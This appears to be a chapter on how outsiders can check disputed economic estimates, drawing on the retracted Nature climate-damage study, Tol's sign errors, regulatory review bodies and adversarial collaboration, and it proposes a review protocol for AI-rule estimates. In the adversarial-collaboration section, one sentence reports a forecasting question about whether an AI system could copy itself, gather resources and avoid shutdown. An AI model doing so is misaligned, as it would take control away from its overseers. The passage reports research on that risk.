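Publishing a model and its inputs lets outsiders check an estimate, but someone still has to check it. Peer reviewers, the few experts a journal asks to assess a paper before accepting it, usually judge the method and the argument without rerunning the calculations, so they can easily miss an input that determines the result.

### The climate paper that depended on Uzbekistan

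In April 2024, *Nature* published a study by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK). They compared economic growth with temperature and rainfall in regions of many countries, and estimated that climate change would lower world income by 19% within 26 years regardless of future emissions. With high emissions, they estimated that world GDP would be 62% lower by 2100, about three times the loss in similar earlier studies.

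Before publication, one referee had "a hard time in believing the results" and asked for more work on possible sources of bias, according to Pielke's *Too Big to Fail*. The referee noticed that the output looked wrong but did not identify which input was responsible.

In November 2024, the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial supervisors, built the paper's damage function into the scenarios that banks use to test their exposure to climate risk. NGFS (2024) reported that projected losses of world GDP in 2050 rose from 2–5% to 7–15%, depending on the scenario, and warned users about the wide uncertainty. According to Pielke, *Nature* had put a notice on the paper two days earlier, warning readers about its reliability.

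The main problem was the data for Uzbekistan. Thomas Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang found that the country's economy appeared to shrink by about 90% in 2000 and rebound a decade later. EHN's *Data glitch in Uzbek GDP skews major climate damage forecast* reports that without Uzbekistan, the loss in 2100 fell from 62% to 23%, and the mid-century loss from 19% to 6%. The authors' institute traced the error to figures for 1995 to 1999, which had been converted at market exchange rates instead of rates that adjust for local prices.

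One small country could matter so much because the usual way of fitting a statistical model minimises the sum of the squared errors. Missing one observation by 90 percentage points therefore counts 900 times as much as missing another by 3 points. Dropping each country in turn shows whether the estimate depends heavily on any one of them. Pielke cites Gregory Hopper of the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for banks, who estimated that confirming the Uzbek problem would have taken about a day. The code and data were public, so a referee or a central bank could have done it.

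Schötz (2025), in *Matters Arising*, found a second problem using the same public files. The study gained most of its data by splitting each country into about 20 regions, and it treated those regions as independent. But regions of one country tend to boom and slump together. After the model had accounted for climate, the correlation between them was still 0.65, on a scale where 1 means that they move in step. A standard formula shows how much information is lost when regions are equally correlated:

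Equivalent number of independent regions = m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If m regions have a correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent regions. With 20 regions and a correlation of 0.65, that is 1.5 independent regions. The formula is exact only for a simple average, but it explains why Schötz's correction widened the uncertainty so much. In the original study, the losses under high and low emissions became statistically distinguishable in 2049, but with the correction they remained indistinguishable until at least 2100.

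Kotz and colleagues corrected the Uzbek data, removed growth figures that spanned two data sources, added a term for trends unrelated to climate, and allowed for correlation between regions within 500 kilometres of each other. PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) gives the revised estimate of the mid-century loss as 17%, with a likely range of 6% to 31%, compared with 11% to 29% before.

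The critics had good reasons not to be satisfied. Dropping Uzbekistan from the original model gives 6%, while the revised model gives 17%, so the answer still depends heavily on modelling choices, some of them made after the critics had found the error. The 500-kilometre limit is also doubtful. In Schötz's analysis of the original model, regions more than 1,000 kilometres apart in the same country were as closely correlated as nearer ones, while neighbouring regions in different countries were much less correlated, which suggests that sharing a national economy matters more than distance.

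The authors retracted the paper on December 3, 2025. The retraction notice, quoted by Retraction Watch (2025), described the changes as "too substantial for a correction". In PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), the authors and the institute took responsibility for the error, thanked the critics by name and promised to resubmit. NGFS had earlier told users that the revision had "limited impacts on results". After the retraction, NGFS (2025) promised to use a new method for the scenarios due at the end of 2026, with help from a new independent scientific committee.

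The retraction doesn't show that climate damage is small. EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken* reports that the institute's estimates, which don't use the Uzbek data, are of the same order of magnitude as the retracted ones. Critics also have positions to defend. Hsiang co-wrote the 2015 study that put the loss in 2100 at about 23%, the same figure the retracted study gives without Uzbekistan. This doesn't weaken the correction, which anyone can repeat, but it is a reason to check critics' work as carefully as the work they criticize.

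Journals are also slow to publish criticism. According to Pielke, Schötz submitted his critique three weeks after the paper came out, and *Nature* published it 15 months later. The central banks adopted the damage function in the meantime.

### Tol's missing minus signs

Errors can also go unnoticed in a table short enough to check by hand. In 2009 the economist Richard Tol published a survey of 14 estimates of how warming would affect the world economy. *Correction and Update* (Tol, 2014) acknowledged that two of the estimates had lost their minus signs, which turned losses into gains. One of the two errors was also in the analysis.

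The wrong signs also affected how readers saw the other estimates. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *A whole fleet of gremlins* (2014), points out that after correction only one study showed a clear gain, an earlier one by Tol that estimated a benefit of 2.3% from one degree of warming. The errors had made that figure look less unusual, and the 2009 article said no estimate was an obvious outlier. The article also found that warming would be beneficial up to about 1.1°C, but this turning point disappeared from the corrected analysis. By then a journalist had cited the article as showing that the overall effect of climate change would probably stay positive until around 2080.

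Outsiders needed several attempts to get the record right. In January 2014, Bob Ward of the London School of Economics (LSE) asked the journal for corrections and the calculations, according to LSE's *JEP email exchange* (2014). The journal issued a correction and then had to correct it. Retraction Watch's *Second correx for controversial paper on the financial benefits of climate change* reports that several people then pointed out more problems, and the editors worked with Tol and outside researchers on a further version. Ward also asked the editor of another journal for the calculations behind a related paper by Tol. The editor replied that he did not have them, according to LSE.

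A draft report by the UN's climate science panel had relied on that related paper. HuffPost UK's *Significant Errors in Study Suggesting Global Warming is Good for the World* says the final version in October 2014 dropped the suggestion that moderate warming would bring net economic benefits.

Checking 14 numbers against their sources takes a day or two. The same check would help with lists of AI growth forecasts, such as the White House's list, which mixes a yearly growth rate with one-off gains.

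### What official reviewers cover

Governments also review the estimates that accompany new rules. In the United States, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House budget office, reviews the analysis behind major federal rules. It normally has up to 90 days and can send a rule back to the agency. Its reviewers see the analysis before the rule takes effect, which journal critics rarely do. But the office answers to the president, whose appointees run most of the agencies that propose the rules. It also applies whatever guidance is in force, so the discount rate it expects can change with the administration.

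The European Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board, made up of Commission officials and outside experts, reviews the Commission's impact assessments. It gave the assessment for the AI Act a negative opinion after a meeting in December 2020 and approved a heavily revised version the following March. The Commission did not prepare a full impact assessment for the Digital Omnibus, so the board had none to review.

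California's Department of Finance comments on the economic assessments of large state regulations, and the agency proposing the regulation has to respond in writing. The comments do not bind the agency, but they put any disagreement on the public record.

None of these bodies reviews private estimates, so they would not have checked the Colorado, Florida, CCIA or Chamber of Commerce figures. Critics of private estimates usually respond after newspapers and lobbyists have started repeating the number, as CEPS did with the €31 billion figure for the AI Act.

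### Comparing models and paying critics

Model comparisons test several estimates at once. Stanford's Energy Modeling Forum has run them since the 1970s. Modelling teams agree on common scenarios, each runs its own model, and the group publishes the results side by side. Because the scenarios are the same, differences between the results come from the models.

*Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025) puts several published damage estimates into one common model. It first reproduces each paper's projection from the original code, then adjusts the code for consistency, and finally checks that the common model gives a similar loss under that paper's own warming assumptions. Readers can see which step changes an estimate.

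Comparing economic models' estimates for AI regulation would take one more step, because REMI and OG-USA don't include AI. Someone would have to translate a rule into a rise in costs for one model and a loss of productivity for the other. That translation would probably be the most useful part of the comparison, since the Colorado and Florida studies assumed 1% for this step. Comparing models can't test an input if every team takes it from the same source.

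Another option is to pay somebody to look for faults. Critics with a stake in the result already look for them without being asked. The Bank Policy Institute published a critique of the central banks' damage function in December 2024, eight months before *Nature* published the two critiques. Its author, Hopper, thought it implausible that a change in temperature affected growth as much seven years later as at first. He was right to question this, but he did not identify the Uzbek error. The ERROR project, based at the University of Bern, pays reviewers a fee plus a bonus that rises with the seriousness of the mistakes they find. Such a bonus should not depend on which way the correction moves the result, or the critic will look for errors in one direction only.

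Paying critics is a good way to find mistakes, such as a wrong currency conversion. It works less well for assumed inputs, because a critic can't show that an assumed 1% rise in production costs is wrong when nobody has measured the true figure.

### Adversarial collaboration

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman proposed that researchers who disagree should design a test together instead of exchanging critiques, which he called adversarial collaboration. In the version he set out with Barbara Mellers and Ralph Hertwig in 2001, a neutral arbiter helps the two sides agree on a study. Before seeing the data, each side writes down which results would change its mind, so that neither can reinterpret the outcome later.

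This worked well in a dispute over money and happiness. Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton had found in 2010 that day-to-day happiness stopped rising at about $75,000 a year, while Matthew Killingsworth found in 2021 that it kept rising. The two sides reanalysed the data with Mellers as arbiter and reported in 2023 that happiness levels off only for the unhappiest fifth of people, at about $100,000. The 2010 study had found a plateau because its survey mostly measured degrees of unhappiness. The two sides could settle the dispute because they had data directly on the question.

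Disputes about AI are harder to settle, as the Forecasting Research Institute found when it ran an adversarial collaboration on AI risk in 2023. It recruited 22 people, half of whom were experts worried about AI and half sceptics, mostly forecasters with excellent records. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the first group and 0.12% in the second. Over eight weeks, each participant spent 25 to 100 hours discussing the question and looking for cruxes, events that would settle part of the disagreement by 2030.

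Neither group moved much towards the other. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main cause. One of the questions whose answer would narrow the gap most was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of roughly 20.

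The two groups' estimates were closer when they were asked about a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a collapse in population or well-being. The sceptics gave a median of 30% and the worried experts 40%. Much of the original disagreement was therefore about how soon the worst would happen and which outcomes to count.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a related 2026 survey by the institute's researchers and several economists, similarly broke down the disagreement among experts, though it was not an adversarial collaboration. The disagreement came mostly from different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from different views of when it would arrive. Critics of an AI growth forecast should therefore look closely at how the model turns capability into output.

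### A protocol for disputed estimates

These examples suggest a procedure that an agency, a legislature or a funder could use for an important estimate of an AI rule.

1. The parties agree on the question in one sentence that names the quantity, the place, the year and the comparison. "What would the law cost?" leads to a different calculation from "Would the law do more good than harm?" If the parties can't choose between two questions, the review answers both.
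2. The authors publish their input table, and the critics name the inputs they dispute. Three to five is usually enough, and each should be able to change the answer substantially.
3. Each side writes down its value for every disputed input, the reason for it, and what evidence would change it and by how much. A third party holds these statements until both are in.
4. A neutral operator reproduces the original result, checks whether it survives leaving out one country, sector or source at a time, and runs the model with both sets of values.
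5. The operator publishes both results on a date fixed in advance, along with the input that accounts for most of the gap.

Suppose a trade body and a consumer group disagree about how much productivity a rule on automated decisions would cost a $30 trillion economy. They use the formula for building up a shock from its parts. The numbers are invented.

| Input | Trade body | Consumer group | Evidence that would change both |
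|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks the rule covers | 10% | 5% | A regulator's count of covered decisions |
| AI's cost saving in those tasks | 30% | 15% | Trials in firms that use the software |
| Share of the saving the rule forfeits | 50% | 10% | A survey of firms that dropped or delayed a tool |
| Yearly loss | $450 billion | $22.5 billion | |

Because the inputs multiply, how much of the gap one input accounts for depends on which estimate is changed, and each side could truthfully publish the percentage it prefers. If the trade body adopts the consumer group's 10% for the forfeited share, its estimated loss falls to $90 billion, which closes 84% of the gap. If the consumer group adopts the trade body's 50% instead, its estimated loss rises to $112.5 billion, which closes only 21%.

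Comparing ratios avoids this problem when the inputs are only multiplied together. The trade body's figure is 20 times the consumer group's (2 × 2 × 5), and the forfeited share contributes the factor of five whichever side's inputs the operator starts from. When an estimate also adds or subtracts terms, as a net benefit does, the operator can change the inputs in every order and average each input's contribution. Here, that method attributes 49% of the dollar gap to the forfeited share and about 25% to each of the other two inputs. By both methods, the survey of firms is the most useful next piece of research.

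The two sides may well not change their opinions, as happened in the study of AI risk. But an official would still know that they disagree mainly about how much of AI's saving the rule would prevent.

### Objections

Opponents of a rule can use a review to delay it. A company that saves money every month a rule is postponed has a reason to dispute inputs for as long as it can. The review therefore needs a fixed time limit, perhaps eight weeks, and the operator should publish when it expires even if one side has sent nothing. The agency should also be free to keep working on the rule during the review. The same applies to reviews of proposals to repeal a rule.

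Cost is a smaller problem. At $100 an hour, the 22 participants in the AI risk study would have cost between $55,000 and $220,000. A review with three people on each side working 40 hours apiece would cost $24,000 at the same rate, plus the operator's time. That is little compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars that California expected its draft rules to cost, but it is a lot for a small consumer group. Whoever commissions the review should therefore pay both sides, because otherwise only well-funded critics will take part.

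Publishing two results can also suggest that both have equal support when one side has measurements and the other has a hunch. Averaging the two makes this worse, and the operator should not do it. It helps to label every value as measured, borrowed, elicited or assumed, and to reject any value given without a reason. If one side's figure comes from a survey of 500 firms and the other's is a round-number guess, readers should be able to see that beside the results.

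The hardest objection to answer is that interested groups may capture the reviewers. People who understand AI systems well enough to judge compliance costs often work for AI companies, hope to, or have built careers opposing them. Letting each side choose its own experts and requiring both to agree on the operator reduces the risk, but it can't help if an affected group, such as job applicants, isn't represented. Publishing the files matters more than finding neutral people, because it lets others check the work of biased ones. *A $28 Trillion Mistake* (Pielke 2026) uses the data and code from two more prominent climate-damage papers to argue that they contain major errors. Pielke is a persistent critic of such research and the claim is a month old, but he has released his own files too, so others can check it.

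### When a lighter review is enough

Most estimates don't need the full protocol. It isn't worth running when the disputed inputs can't change the sign of the net benefit, or when a rule costs a few million dollars and is easy to reverse. For a think tank's brief, one outsider may need only a day to check the summary against the body, trace the largest inputs to their sources and rerun the model without the most unusual data.

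The full protocol is worth using when officials are about to rely on the estimate, the rule is large or hard to reverse, and the parties disagree about an input that could change the decision. The $50 million threshold that triggers California's economic assessments is a reasonable starting point for judging size. A brief's estimate can come to meet these conditions after publication, as Colorado's 1% figure did when the Chamber of Commerce used it in a national estimate. Whoever wants to rely on the figure should then commission the review.
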